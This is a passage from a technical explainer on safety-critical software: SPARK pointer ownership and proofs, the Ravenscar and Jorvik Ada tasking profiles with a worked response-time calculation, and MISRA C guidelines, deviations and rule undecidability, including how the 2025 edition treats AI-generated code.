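`Y` now has an unnamed pointer type, which makes it a borrower. The assignment `Y := Y.Next` becomes a reborrow, after which `Y` refers to part of what it had already borrowed. A borrower may move deeper into a structure this way but may not jump to a different one. When `Y` goes out of scope, `X` automatically regains the whole list.

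This satisfies the ownership rules, but proving that every element ends up as zero still requires a loop invariant. The invariant can't describe the current contents of `X`, because the program may not read `X` during the borrow. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* solves this with an invariant stating that if the part of the list from `Y` onwards is all zero when the borrow ends, the whole list will be too.

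Before the loop, `Y` is the whole list, so the invariant is trivially true. Each pass zeroes one cell and steps past it, and the program then has no name it can use to change that cell until the borrow ends. When the loop finishes, `Y` is null and no cells remain, so the whole list must be zero.

### What ownership still rules out

SPARK programs can build lists and trees, but not structures in which two pointers that can modify data lead to the same cell. This excludes doubly linked lists, in which both neighbours of a middle cell point to it, and graphs in which two branches share a part. Dross and Kanig also note that a traversal that keeps a stack of places to return to cannot be written as a loop in SPARK.

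A team that needs a doubly linked list can use one from SPARK's library. AdaCore's *SPARK Libraries* explains that the library's containers have contracts written in SPARK, but their implementation is not in SPARK. GNATprove can therefore prove that a program uses the list correctly, but only on the assumption that the list itself is implemented correctly.

Claire Dross has also tried to do without ownership. AdaCore's *Handling Aliasing through Pointers in SPARK* (2022) describes an experiment in which she hid the pointers from GNATprove and modelled memory as one large map from addresses to objects. Even a procedure that swaps two values needed three extra lines in its contract to say that nothing else in memory had changed. To prove that appending one singly linked list to another gives a valid list, she had to write six lemmas and prove them by induction. With SPARK's usual pointers,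 an append procedure needs no contract or ghost code. Dross says some of that difference may be due to GNATprove's built-in support for pointers, but she expects that much of the extra work would remain even if the tool supported aliasing directly.

The 2019 version also let pointers refer only to dynamically allocated memory. AdaCore's *SPARK 20 Release Notes* state that GNATprove did not yet look for memory leaks, where a program loses track of memory without releasing it. GNATprove now checks for leaks, and pointers may also refer to local variables, constants and subprograms.

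Ownership resolves only one of the three objections to pointers in 1988, the one about aliasing. It doesn't make a program's memory needs easier to predict or its machine code easier to check, so teams still have good reasons to avoid dynamic allocation in a small embedded controller.

### Exceptions and invalid data

Exception handlers returned to SPARK later than pointers did. Before SPARK 24, programs could include `raise` statements, but GNATprove tried to prove that those statements could never run. AdaCore's *SPARK, Beyond Normal Termination* (2023) explains that this was inadequate because a precondition can rule out a bad argument but can hardly rule out every file system failure. Programmers also wanted to verify the code that recovers from errors.

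Since SPARK 24, a procedure's contract can list the exceptions it may pass to its caller, with a condition for each. One of AdaCore's examples converts a string `S` to a number, and its contract includes `Empty_Input => S'Length = 0`. GNATprove checks that the procedure raises `Empty_Input` only when the string is empty, and follows the path from the `raise` statement to the handler like any other path. Ordinary functions still can't pass on exceptions. According to AdaCore's *SPARK 25 Release Notes*, SPARK 25 extends this ability to functions the programmer has marked as having side effects, mainly to make it easier to call C libraries.

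AdaCore's *SPARK 26 Release Notes* describe a way to relax the assumption that every variable holds a valid value of its type. Raw data may contain a bit pattern that is invalid for the type the program gives it. Programmers can now mark a variable as potentially invalid, and GNATprove then adds a validity check wherever the program uses its value.

### The cost of a wider subset

Each addition makes SPARK usable for more programs. Before 2019, a team that wanted a list or tree built from pointers had to write it in full Ada and give GNATprove only its interface. Existing Ada code benefits less because it usually breaks the ownership rules. Dross and Kanig could not find suitable code to test their work on, so they wrote six examples.

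Those examples vary greatly in difficulty. The list-zeroing program has 57 lines, including 8 of ghost code, and GNATprove analysed it in 4 seconds. A program for red-black trees, a kind of self-balancing search tree, has 611 lines, of which 384 are ghost code, 107 are specification and about 120 are ordinary code. GNATprove analysed it in 258 seconds.

Pointers are probably not the main reason for that effort. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* reports that an earlier red-black tree library without dynamic allocation had five times as much ghost code as ordinary code, compared with about three times in the pointer version. The two proofs may not cover exactly the same properties, but both had to show that a complicated algorithm works. A team that uses pointers and only wants to rule out run-time errors will usually have much less to write.

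Proofs that need this much guidance are also fragile. If a condition depends on a single prover, a small change to the program or to GNATprove may make the proof fail. An engineer then has to repair the proof, even if the program is still correct. SPARK 26, for example, changed what equality means in the models that describe library containers. AdaCore warns that this may affect whether GNATprove can prove a program, though it cannot affect how the program runs. To help teams find weak points, SPARK 25 began listing the ten checks that took the provers longest.

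Adding features to SPARK can also make its proofs unsound. Programmers can now attach conditions to types, and the proof of such a condition may rely on a function whose own proof relies on the condition. This circular reasoning can make GNATprove accept something false. AdaCore used to document it as a limitation of the tool, and added automatic detection of many such cycles in SPARK 25.

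## The Ravenscar profile: Ada tasks whose timing can be calculated

A SPARK proof can establish that a controller computes the right valve position, but not that it does so in time. Timing is hard to establish in a program with several tasks, so teams writing critical software traditionally used a cyclic executive instead, a single loop that calls a series of procedures in a fixed order. Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega (2017), in *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile*, explain that such a loop is easy to analyse but hard to design for larger systems, and that programmers may have to split their code artificially to fit the schedule. The Ravenscar profile lets programmers use tasks and still analyse the timing.

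### Why tasks are hard to time

A single processor runs one task at a time. Each task has a priority, and the scheduler runs the ready task with the highest priority. If a higher-priority task becomes ready, it preempts the current task, which has to wait. To work out how long a task might wait, engineers need to know every higher-priority task and how often it runs. They can't list those tasks in advance if the program creates new ones while it is running.

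Tasks also wait for one another. In full Ada, two tasks can meet in a rendezvous, where the first to arrive waits for the other. A `select` statement lets a task wait for several events at once and continue with whichever comes first. The length of these waits depends on the paths that other tasks take through their code.

Shared data causes two more problems. In a deadlock, one task holds lock A and waits for lock B while another holds B and waits for A, so neither ever continues. In a priority inversion, an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one. Suppose a controller has an urgent sensor task, a less urgent valve task and a display task with the lowest priority. The display task has locked data that the sensor task needs, so the sensor task waits. Then the valve task becomes ready and preempts the display task. The sensor task is now waiting for the valve task, which doesn't even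 use the data. With enough medium-priority tasks, this wait has no limit.

Ceiling locking solves both problems on a single processor. The programmer gives each shared object a ceiling priority at least as high as that of the most urgent task that uses it, and any task using the object runs at the ceiling priority. The display task would therefore briefly run at the sensor task's priority, and the valve task could not preempt it. Deadlock is impossible because, while one task holds the object, no other task that uses it can run.

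### The response-time equation

With these rules in place, engineers can calculate a task's worst response time, R, from its release to its completion:

R = C + B + Σⱼ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

- C is the task's own worst-case execution time, the longest it could need if nothing interrupted it.
- B is the blocking time, the longest that a less urgent task can hold it up by running at a raised priority.
- The sum covers every task j with a higher priority. Tⱼ is that task's period, the shortest time between two of its releases, and Cⱼ is its worst-case execution time.
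- The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up", so ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times that task j can start within R.

Suppose the controller's three tasks have the following values, in milliseconds, and each must finish before its next release. The sensor and display tasks share an object, which the display task uses for at most 1 ms at a time.

| Task | C | T | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
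| Valve | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Display | 3 | 12 | 0 | 10 |

The valve task has a blocking time of 1 even though it never uses the shared object, because it can't run while the display task is at the sensor task's priority. No task is less urgent than the display task, so nothing can block it.

No task is more urgent than the sensor task, so its response time is just 1 + 1 = 2. For the valve task, R = 4 satisfies the equation, since 2 + 1 + ⌈4/4⌉ × 1 = 4. R appears on both sides because a longer response gives other tasks more chances to interrupt. Engineers therefore start with R = C and put each result back into the right-hand side until it stops changing or passes the deadline. For the display task:

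1. R = 3 gives 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6
2. R = 6 gives 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7
3. R = 7 gives 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9
4. R = 9 gives 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10
5. R = 10 gives 10 again

A timeline confirms the result. If all three tasks become ready at time 0, the sensor task runs from 0 to 1, 4 to 5 and 8 to 9, and the valve task from 1 to 3 and 6 to 8. The display task runs in the gaps, from 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 9 to 10. All three meet their deadlines of 4, 6 and 12.

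A quicker test adds up the share of the processor that each task needs, C / T. If *n* independent periodic tasks have deadlines equal to their periods, and tasks with shorter periods have higher priorities, all will meet their deadlines if the total is at most *n*(2^(1/*n*) − 1). The limit for three tasks is about 0.78. The tasks above need 0.83, so they fail the test although they always meet their deadlines. The test is therefore sufficient but not necessary, though Burns and colleagues mistakenly call it "necessary but not sufficient".

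### What each restriction secures

One directive, `pragma Profile (Ravenscar);`, switches on 26 restrictions together with rules for scheduling and locking. A typical task under the profile looks like this:

```ada
task body Sensor is
   Period : constant Time_Span := Milliseconds (4);
   Next   : Time := Clock;
begin
   loop
      Read_Sensor;
      Next := Next + Period;
      delay until Next;
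   end loop;
end Sensor;
```

Tasks share data mainly through protected objects, which let only one task at a time change the data inside. A protected object may have an entry, a procedure whose caller waits until a condition, called the barrier, is true. Most of the main restrictions protect a particular part of the calculation:

| Restriction | What would fail without it |
|---|---|
| The program declares all its tasks at the outermost level, never creates or aborts any, and never changes their assigned priorities | The sum would have no fixed list of tasks to cover, and engineers could not work out how much memory the tasks need |
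| Each protected object has at most one entry, at most one task waits there, and the barrier is a single true-or-false value | A task's wait would depend on its place in a queue and on which entry the system served first, and the equation has no term for either |
| No `select` statements and no rendezvous | A task could wait for as long as another task's code happened to take, so its response time would have no calculable limit |
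| Delays must be absolute (`delay until`) | A task's releases could drift, so T would not describe when it runs |
| Ceiling locking | B would have no limit, and tasks could deadlock |

The profile forbids relative delays because preemption can make a task wake late. Suppose a task calculates that it should sleep for 3 ms, but a more urgent task preempts it for 2 ms before it goes to sleep. With a relative delay, it would still sleep for the full 3 ms and wake 2 ms late. `delay until` takes an absolute time, so the preemption doesn't change when the task is due to wake.

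Other restrictions keep the run-time library simple. This library comes with the compiler and contains the code that switches between tasks, so a team seeking certification needs evidence that it is reliable too. Supporting Ada's `abort` statement, for instance, makes programs larger and slower even if they never use it, according to AdaCore's *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021).

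The profile alone doesn't make a program analysable. It doesn't restrict the sequential code inside a task, where a loop with no known limit would make C impossible to determine. The response-time calculation also requires each task to be released by only one kind of event, either a time or a signal, and the profile doesn't enforce this.

### What the calculation takes on trust

The worst-case execution times are the least certain inputs. Engineers measure them, calculate them with a static analysis tool, or do both. Measurements can miss the slowest path. Static analysis requires knowing how many times each loop can repeat and which procedure each call reaches.

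An error in one task's C can also make another task late. If the sensor task really takes 2 ms instead of 1, the valve task's response time rises from 4 ms to 7 ms and exceeds its 6 ms deadline, although nobody has changed the valve task's code. Brach, in *User Experiences with the Aonix ObjectAda RAVEN Ravenscar Profile Implementation*, describes a worse case, in which a task needs longer than its own period. When it reaches `delay until`, its next release time has already passed, so it continues without waiting and starves the less urgent tasks. The profile excludes the timers that could trigger a response to such an overrun. Burns and colleagues admit that this makes it harder for programs to recover from timing errors.

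For a task released by a signal, T is an assumption about the outside world, and a faulty device may send signals more often than its designers expected. A programmer can enforce a minimum gap between releases with an extra `delay until`. The calculation must also include the time the processor takes to switch tasks and handle interrupts. The Ada standard requires compiler vendors to document some of these overheads but, as Burns and colleagues point out, not the time taken to switch between tasks.

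On a system with several processors, the profile lets programmers assign each task permanently to one of them, but the Ada Reference Manual's *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles* warns that "many guarantees of single CPU scheduling no longer apply". Even a perfect calculation only compares response times with the deadlines that engineers have chosen, so they have to determine separately whether 6 ms is soon enough to move the valve.

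### From a Yorkshire village to spacecraft

The profile takes its name from Ravenscar, a village in Yorkshire where the 8th International Real-Time Ada Workshop met in April 1997. The participants had defined the profile in nearly its present form by the end of the workshop. A later workshop agreed on the formal definition in 2002, and GCC's *Pragma Profile* lists it as standard from Ada 2005 onwards.

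The best-documented early uses are in space. De la Puente's *Status and Future of the Ravenscar Profile*, a record of a 2003 workshop session, mentions the Beagle 2 Mars lander and the European Robot Arm. It also reports an evaluation for the European Space Agency, in which six companies tried the profile on programs from earlier space projects. All six found it a good match for typical space applications, but they all needed timeouts, and most had trouble with them.

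In full Ada, a seven-line `select` statement lets a task give up waiting after a set time. The Ravenscar version by Burns and colleagues takes nearly 60 lines, with two protected objects and an extra task as a timer. The timer task also breaks a rule that the response-time calculation relies on, that each task has only one kind of release, because it waits first for a signal and then until a set time.

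The developers of GOCE, a European satellite that measured Earth's gravity, followed that rule strictly. They allowed each task to wait at only one point in its code and only one task to call each entry. Steiger's *Weathering the Storm* explains that their software ran all the satellite's system-level functions, including the control system for drag compensation. Vardanega's *Ravenscar Design Patterns?* examines the rule's effect on a task that regularly read the on-board clock. The clock was on a separate unit, so the task had to wait twice, once for the next reading to be due and once for the answer to arrive. The developers had to split the task into a "starter" task that sent the request and a "continuer" task that handled the reply.

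They then found it difficult to divide one deadline between two tasks, because the delay between them depended on how many other requests were using the same channel. They also complained that algorithms spread over several tasks were harder to follow, and that the extra effort hadn't produced a cleaner design. Vardanega, who helped write the guide to the profile, replies that designers of such systems must not hide a wait inside a low-level procedure, because it affects the timing of everything that calls the procedure. That is a good reason for the rule, but following it still made the developers' work harder, and Vardanega agrees that they needed better guidance.

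Brach reports that CMC Electronics, a Canadian company, used the profile for mission-critical avionics. The company was satisfied overall but found that even simple ways of sharing a resource required many protected objects. The evidence from rail is much weaker. A compiler vendor told the 2003 workshop that the profile appeared to be in use in ground transport, and AdaCore's *Introduction* to its railway tools suggests the profile for the higher integrity levels, but neither names a system.

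### Jorvik, the looser profile

Ravenscar users who only needed predictable timing had to accept restrictions meant for programs that undergo the strictest certification. In 2016 AdaCore developed a looser profile for these users, which became part of Ada 2022 under the name Jorvik. It removes six of Ravenscar's restrictions and relaxes a seventh. Under Jorvik, a protected object may have several entries, several tasks may queue at each entry, and programs may use relative delays.

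A buffer between two tasks shows why users wanted this. The task that adds items must wait when the buffer is full, and the task that removes them must wait when it is empty, so the natural design has two entries. Under Ravenscar, Burns and colleagues instead use a protected object without entries and two separate signalling objects. Jorvik lets the programmer write both entries directly, with barriers such as `Count > 0`, where Ravenscar would require a separate variable, such as `Not_Empty`, that the programmer updates by hand.

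AdaCore argues that such workarounds move complexity from the run-time library into the application code, which the team must analyse. If the team also has to certify the library, keeping complexity out of it can favour Ravenscar. Engineers can still calculate response times under Jorvik, but they have to limit each queue's length and allow for the time tasks spend in it. AdaCore continues to recommend Ravenscar for programs that need certification or formal safety analysis.

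### How SPARK rules out data races

SPARK accepts tasks only under one of the two profiles, and adds rules to prevent data races, in which one task changes a variable while another is using it without protection. AdaCore's *Tasks and Synchronization* explains that tasks may share only constants and objects with built-in protection, such as protected objects. Any other variable must belong to a single task or a single protected object. GNATprove traces which tasks can access which variables, including through chains of calls. It also checks statically that no two tasks can call the same Ravenscar entry. An ordinary compiler may leave this check until run time.

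AdaCore's *Concurrency and Ravenscar Profile* gives an example in which several tasks run `Num_Accounts := Num_Accounts + 1`. GNATprove reports a possible data race. The programmer can remove it by declaring the variable atomic, so that each read or write happens in one step, and copying its value to a temporary variable before adding one. GNATprove then reports no errors, but the count can still be wrong. If two tasks both read 7 before either writes, both will write 8, when the count should be 9.

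Moving the whole increment into a protected object fixes the count. If the program must also stay below a maximum number of accounts, the test and the increment have to happen together, because otherwise another task could add an account between them. AdaCore's final version therefore uses an entry that makes callers wait once the maximum is reached. GNATprove also accepts the earlier versions, since they contain no data race, so the programmer has to notice that they don't do what the program needs.

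## MISRA C: rules, categories and recorded deviations

MISRA C has a more modest aim than SPARK. Its guidelines define a subset of C in which "the opportunity to make mistakes is either removed or reduced", a phrase that Bagnara and colleagues quote from the 2012 edition. A program may follow every guideline and still contain mistakes, or break one and be correct. Rule 11.4, for example, restricts conversions between integers and pointers because they can produce invalid addresses, but embedded software often has to turn a fixed number into a pointer to reach a hardware register. Bagnara and colleagues interpret such guidelines as allowing programmers to use the dangerous construct if they need it, use it safely and can quickly convince a colleague of both. MISRA C therefore includes a procedure for exceptions.

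### Five editions

The MISRA project began in 1990 as part of a British government programme. In 1994 it published guidelines for vehicle software that called for a restricted subset of a standard programming language. Ford and Land Rover were already writing in-house rules for C, and the first edition of MISRA C, published in 1998, merged the two sets. The counts below come from Banks's *MISRA* (2025), training slides by the chairman of the MISRA C Working Group.

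| Edition | C standards covered | Guidelines | Mandatory | Required | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | C90 | 127 | none | 94 | 33 |
| 2004 | C90 | 142 | none | 121 | 21 |
| 2012 | C90, C99 | 159 | 10 | 110 | 39 |
| 2023 | C90, C99, C11, C18 | 221 | 23 | 151 | 47 |
| 2025 | C90, C99, C11, C18 | 223, including one disapplied | 22 | 153 | 47 |

The 2004 edition covered critical systems in general, not only vehicles. According to MISRA, it also split complex rules into simpler ones and removed the option of working without a checking tool. The 2012 edition added the mandatory category and explained the reasons for each guideline better. Later additions included 14 security guidelines in 2016 and rules for multithreading.

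The 2025 edition is a minor update. Perforce's *What Developers Need to Know About MISRA C:2025* (2025) gives a total of 225 guidelines. Banks's figure of 223 fits better with LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025), which lists four new guidelines and two deletions, though Banks works for LDRA. Of the 16 current working group members on Banks's list, nine work for companies that sell checking tools and seven for companies that use the guidelines.

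### Rules, directives and categories

A guideline is either a rule or a directive. The source code alone is enough to judge whether a program complies with a rule, although for some rules no tool can give a definite answer for every program. Judging compliance with a directive also requires information from outside the code, such as the design or the requirements. One directive, for instance, concerns tracing code back to the requirements it implements. The 2025 edition has 201 rules and 22 directives.

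Each guideline also has a category, which determines what happens when code breaks it:

| Category | If the code breaks the guideline | How a project may change the category |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | The project can't claim compliance | It may not |
| Required | The team needs an approved deviation | It may make the guideline mandatory |
| Advisory | The team identifies the violation but needs no deviation | It may make the guideline required or mandatory, or disapply it |
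| Disapplied | The team ignores the violation | It may bring the guideline back |

The customer and the supplier agree on any changes to guideline categories at the start of a project and record them in a re-categorization plan. They must give a reason for each advisory guideline they disapply. In the 2025 edition, Rule 15.5, which says a function should have only one exit, became the first guideline to be disapplied by default.

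### Four guidelines in code

Rule 9.1 is mandatory. It forbids a program to read a local variable before giving it a value:

```c
/* Offending */
uint16_t level;
if (sensor_ready())
{
    level = read_sensor();
}
send(level);

/* Compliant */
uint16_t level = LEVEL_UNKNOWN;
if (sensor_ready())
{
    level = read_sensor();
}
send(level);
```

If the sensor isn't ready, the version that breaks the rule reads a variable that has not been assigned a value, which is undefined behaviour. In practice it will often send whatever was left in memory.

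If an analyser could prove that the sensor is always ready by this point, the first version would obey the rule, but Bagnara and colleagues argue that it would still miss the rule's purpose. Reviewers also have to confirm that the variable gets the right value, and an analyser can follow assignments through nested loops far better than they can. Bagnara and colleagues consider the code unsatisfactory if a reviewer needs more than about a minute to check each variable. They prefer a cruder check, like the one in Java compilers, which doesn't depend on deep analysis.

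Rule 10.6 is required. It covers calculations whose result goes into a wider type than the operands have:

```c
uint16_t qty, time_step;

/* Offending */
uint32_t prod = qty * time_step;

/* Compliant */
uint32_t prod = (uint32_t)qty * (uint32_t)time_step;
```

C ignores the destination when it chooses the type for a multiplication, so the 32-bit `prod` does not make the offending version multiply in 32 bits. With a compiler whose ordinary integers have 16 bits, 300 × 300 gives 24,464 instead of 90,000. The compliant version converts both operands first, so the result fits.

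Rule 11.11 is advisory and new in 2025. It tells programmers to write out any comparison between a pointer and `NULL`, the value of a pointer that leads nowhere:

```c
if (p)         { use(p); }   /* Offending */
if (p != NULL) { use(p); }   /* Compliant */
```

Both lines do the same thing. The rule exists for human readers, who may otherwise take `p` for a number or a true-or-false value.

Directive 4.14 is required, and concerns values that come from outside the program. Here a message from another control unit contains a gear number:

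```c
/* Offending */
ratio = gear_ratio[message.gear];

/* Compliant */
if (message.gear < GEAR_COUNT)
{
    ratio = gear_ratio[message.gear];
}
else
{
    reject_message();
}
```

A faulty message could make the first version read beyond the end of the array. This guideline is a directive because the source code may not show that `message` comes from another unit. A tool can help if someone specifies which data is untrusted.

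### One violation, from detection to approval

MISRA (2020) sets out the compliance procedure and illustrates it with a deviation from Rule 10.6 in a vehicle project that has to multiply two 16-bit numbers many times a second. The programmers would normally write the compliant version, with both conversions, but a timing analysis showed that it was far too slow because the compiler translated it into a call to a library routine. The routine could take 100 clock cycles, although the processor could do the multiplication in one. When the programmers removed the conversions, the compiler used the fast instruction, but the code broke the rule.

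**Detection.** A project must have an enforcement plan that lists, for each guideline, the tool message or manual review that will reveal a violation. Engineers must classify each message as a real violation, a possible violation, a false alarm or some other problem. If they leave the code unchanged after a possible violation or a false alarm, they must record why, and a qualified person must approve the record. In this example the violation is real.

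**The decision to fix or deviate.** MISRA prefers a fix. It doesn't allow deviations for a programmer's convenience, or where the team could reasonably write the code another way. The team in the example considered four alternatives:

- A faster clock would have to run at ten times the current speed, which is beyond the processor's limit.
- A different processor would add about $250,000 to the project's costs and delay it.
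- The only other compiler was unsupported and not good enough for the project.
- The team could rewrite the slow library routine, but the compiler's vendor would not support the change.

The team therefore asked for a deviation. MISRA accepts four kinds of reason: better overall code quality, access to hardware, problems combining a project's code with outside code, and violations inside that outside code. Speed counts as part of code quality. The slow version put the vehicle's legal emissions target at risk, with more than $10 million at stake.

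A deviation record identifies the guideline, the circumstances in which a violation is acceptable, the reason, the technical background and any precautions. It must also let a reviewer find every place where the code breaks the guideline, which the example record does with ten numbered tags. The example record refers to a deviation permit, a reusable description of an acceptable exception. This permit covers only multiplying exactly two 16-bit operands to give a 32-bit result, so a programmer can't use it to excuse an addition or a longer formula.

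The software team leader signed the request on 14 March 2015, and the engineering director approved it on 12 April. The team then put the multiplication into a macro, a named piece of code that the compiler pastes in wherever the name appears, and added a comment that suppresses the checker's warning there. Using a macro instead of a function goes against Directive 4.9, but that directive is only advisory, so the team needs no second deviation.

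MISRA's example also shows how easily such a record can be wrong. The record states that both versions of the code give the same results and that breaking the rule has no consequences, which is false for large inputs. This compiler's ordinary integers have 32 bits, so without the conversions C turns each operand into a *signed* 32-bit integer. If `qty` and `time_step` are both 50,000, the product is 2.5 billion, which is too large for that type, so the behaviour is undefined. The compiler may well produce the right answer anyway, but the C standard doesn't require it to. The compliant version avoids the problem by using unsigned integers, which can hold any product of two 16-bit numbers. A sound record would have stated a limit on the inputs or cited a guarantee from the compiler's vendor.

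The faulty deviation may therefore lead to a breach of another guideline, Rule 1.3, which forbids undefined behaviour. MISRA warns that the protection one guideline gives may depend on compliance with another, and asks that especially knowledgeable people approve deviations. Neither the example's two signatories nor the reviewers of MISRA's document seem to have noticed the problem.

### What a compliance claim means

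At the end of the project, the supplier produces a compliance summary with an entry for every guideline. Each entry gives one of four results: compliant, deviations, violations (without deviations) or disapplied. The result for a mandatory guideline must be "compliant". A required guideline may also have "deviations", and an advisory one may have any of the four results. In the example, the entry for Rule 10.6 would be "deviations", and the project could still claim to be MISRA compliant.

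A project can therefore be MISRA compliant and still violate some guidelines. Under the 2025 edition, it could in principle deviate from all 153 required guidelines if it had a good reason for each deviation and followed the procedure. But MISRA has found that projects only ever have a compelling reason to deviate from a small number of required guidelines, and it suggests that they treat many of the others as mandatory. A customer can also limit deviations in the contract.

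A claim of MISRA compliance applies to a project, never to a whole company, and the supplier has to support it by giving the customer the enforcement plan, the compliance summary, any permits and the deviation records. The customer can't tell from the words "MISRA compliant" alone how many deviations the code has. In the example, the documents let the customer find all ten multiplications and question the reasoning behind them.

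A supplier may apply a less strict plan to a purchased library, since it usually can't change the library's code, but the combined summary must then show the weaker result for each guideline. Code from outside the project can also cause violations in the project's own files. MISRA gives the example of a purchased header file that defines a macro for testing pointers as `((a) != 0)`. The definition breaks no rule, but using the macro on a pointer in the project's code breaks Rule 11.9, because it compares the pointer with `0` instead of `NULL`. MISRA adds that compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for outside code to be of good quality.

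In SPARK, by contrast, GNATprove would report a possible overflow for an equivalent multiplication of signed 32-bit integers. An engineer could override the message, but would have seen it first. MISRA does expect a project to have a process for showing that run-time errors such as overflow are absent, but lets the team choose the method.

### Code that a machine wrote

Engineers were generating C automatically long before language models could write it. They draw a control system as a diagram in a modelling tool such as Simulink, and a code generator translates the diagram into C. MISRA published guidance on such code in 2007 and merged it into MISRA C in 2012. According to Banks, automatically generated code now has a separate re-categorization plan, with versions for the 2023 and 2025 editions of MISRA C.

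The separate categories make sense because some guidelines exist only for human readers. In *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* (Flaherty, 2025), Jill Britton of Perforce describes automatically generated code as code that no human reads or modifies. Such code doesn't need a rule against names that differ only in similar characters, such as the letter `l` and the digit `1`. Other guidelines still matter because a generator can also produce undefined behaviour. MISRA (2025) therefore says that similar criteria can apply to generated and handwritten code, and recommends further guidelines for the diagrams themselves.

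MISRA defines an automatic code generator as a tool that translates a model from a modelling language into a programming language, and compares the process to compilation. A language model that writes C from a request in English doesn't fit that definition. DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* (2025), an announcement from a company that sells MISRA checkers, states that under the 2025 edition teams should treat AI-generated code like handwritten code, and that the edition does not recommend using the separate categories for it. A violation in AI-generated code would then need a fix or a signed deviation, like any other violation.

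Michał Rozenau of Parasoft, a member of a MISRA working group, says in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (2025) that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory for AI-generated code. Both accounts are a vendor's paraphrase, and "not recommended" is much weaker than "mandatory", but in both, AI-generated code doesn't qualify for the relaxed treatment.

Rozenau attributes this to language models lacking the deterministic guarantees of model-based generators. Those guarantees matter under the car standard ISO 26262, which requires engineers to run the diagram and the generated code on the same test cases and check that the results are comparable. Engineers can't run a request written in English, so they can't compare its results with those of the code.

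## Decidable and undecidable rules, and why checking tools disagree

A MISRA project needs a tool to find violations, whether a person, a code generator or a language model wrote the code. MISRA accepts that engineers could in theory check code by reading it, but expects this to be extremely slow and error-prone. However, for about a quarter of the rules, no tool can give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program.

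A property of programs is decidable if an algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given program has it. For example, a tool can decide whether a program contains exactly three `if` statements by counting them. Whether a program ever divides by zero is undecidable, as is almost everything else an engineer would like to know about a program's behaviour.

### Why a perfect checker can't exist

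Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, retell the classic argument for C programmers. Suppose that somebody has written a function `halts(P, I)`, which returns true if the program in file `P` eventually ends when it reads the input in file `I`, and false if it runs for ever. The function is always right and always returns an answer. A programmer could then use it like this:

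```c
int main(int argc, char **argv)
{
    const char *program = argv[1];
    while (halts(program, program))
    {
        printf("still running\n");
    }
    return 0;
}
```

This program takes the name of a source file and calls `halts` to find out whether the program in that file would end if it read its own source code. When the programmer runs it on its own source file, it loops forever if `halts` returns true and ends at once if `halts` returns false. Either way, the answer from `halts` is wrong, so the function cannot exist.

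The result extends to division by zero. Suppose that `divides_by_zero(P, I)` is a perfect checker for that fault. It could be used to build `halts`:

1. Take any program and make a copy of it.
2. In the copy, replace every division with code that tests for zero first, so that none of them can fail.
3. Just before each point where the copy can end, insert a deliberate division by zero.
4. Run the checker on the copy, which divides by zero if and only if the original program ends.

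Since `halts` is impossible, the perfect checker is impossible too. Inserting a different fault in step 3 gives the same result for buffer overflows and other run-time errors.

A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it ended or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. However, the argument rules out only a checker that works for *every* program, and a tool may well give the right answer for the program a team has written.

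### How many MISRA rules are undecidable

As a rule of thumb, a MISRA rule is decidable if it depends only on what is visible in the source text, such as types, names and the presence of a `goto`. It is almost certainly undecidable if it depends on the value a variable holds or on whether the program ever reaches a certain line.

Bagnara and colleagues counted 37 undecidable rules among the 158 in MISRA C:2012 with its second amendment. In the 2025 edition, 51 of the 201 rules are undecidable, according to the *MISRA C* section of AdaCore's manual for the CodeSonar analyser. Most of the additions concern threads.

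| Edition | Rules | Undecidable | Mandatory | Required | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISRA C:2012 with Amendment 2 | 158 | 37 | 11 | 22 | 4 |
| MISRA C:2025 | 201 | 51 | 16 | 32 | 3 |

The last three columns divide the undecidable rules by category. The 2025 edition has 22 mandatory guidelines, which a project may never break. Sixteen of them are undecidable, so no tool can check them completely.

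A tool may miss violations of a rule that its vendor lists as supported. MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* says the tool covers 44 of 51 undecidable rules, but that it shows only a subset of the possible issues for these rules.

### A safe program that is hard to check

Rule 9.1, the mandatory rule against reading an unset local variable, is undecidable. This code obeys it:

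```c
uint16_t level;
bool found = false;

for (uint8_t i = 0U; i < SENSOR_COUNT; i++)
{
    if (sensor_ready(i))
    {
        level = read_sensor(i);
        found = true;
    }
}
if (found)
{
    send(level);
}
```

The program sends `level` only if `found` is true, and `found` becomes true only after `level` has received a value. To establish this, a tool has to track the connection between the two variables through every pass of the loop. A simpler tool that tracks each variable separately will find only that, after the loop, `level` may or may not have a value and `found` may be true or false, so it can't determine whether the last `if` is safe.

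Now suppose that the programmer had put `found = true;` one line lower, outside the inner `if`. If no sensor is ready, the program will send a value that nobody has set. The simpler tool reaches the same inconclusive result as before, so its report depends on what its makers do with uncertainty:

| When unsure, the tool | Safe version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| keeps quiet | No message | No message, and the fault gets through |
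| reports a violation | False alarm | Correct warning |
| reports a possible violation | Caution | Caution |

Only the third tool accurately shows an engineer what it has established. Bagnara and colleagues say that several tools can't identify the cases where their results are uncertain, so they can't warn about them. The researchers consider a tool that gives no such warnings unsuitable for safety-related work.

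A better analyser could settle both versions of this example, but there would be some other program it couldn't settle. Sometimes the code an analyser needs is elsewhere. MISRA gives the example of a function that passes the address of an unset variable to a function `f` in another file and then reads the variable. The read is safe only if `f` sets the variable.

### Stricter rules that a tool can decide

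The alternative is to change the rule. Java compilers reject a program if any path through the source text reads a variable before setting it, and they mostly ignore whether the program could ever take that path. This kind of check always gives a definite answer. It would reject both versions of the sensor code, and the programmer would have to rewrite the safe one, for example by declaring `uint16_t level = LEVEL_UNKNOWN;`.

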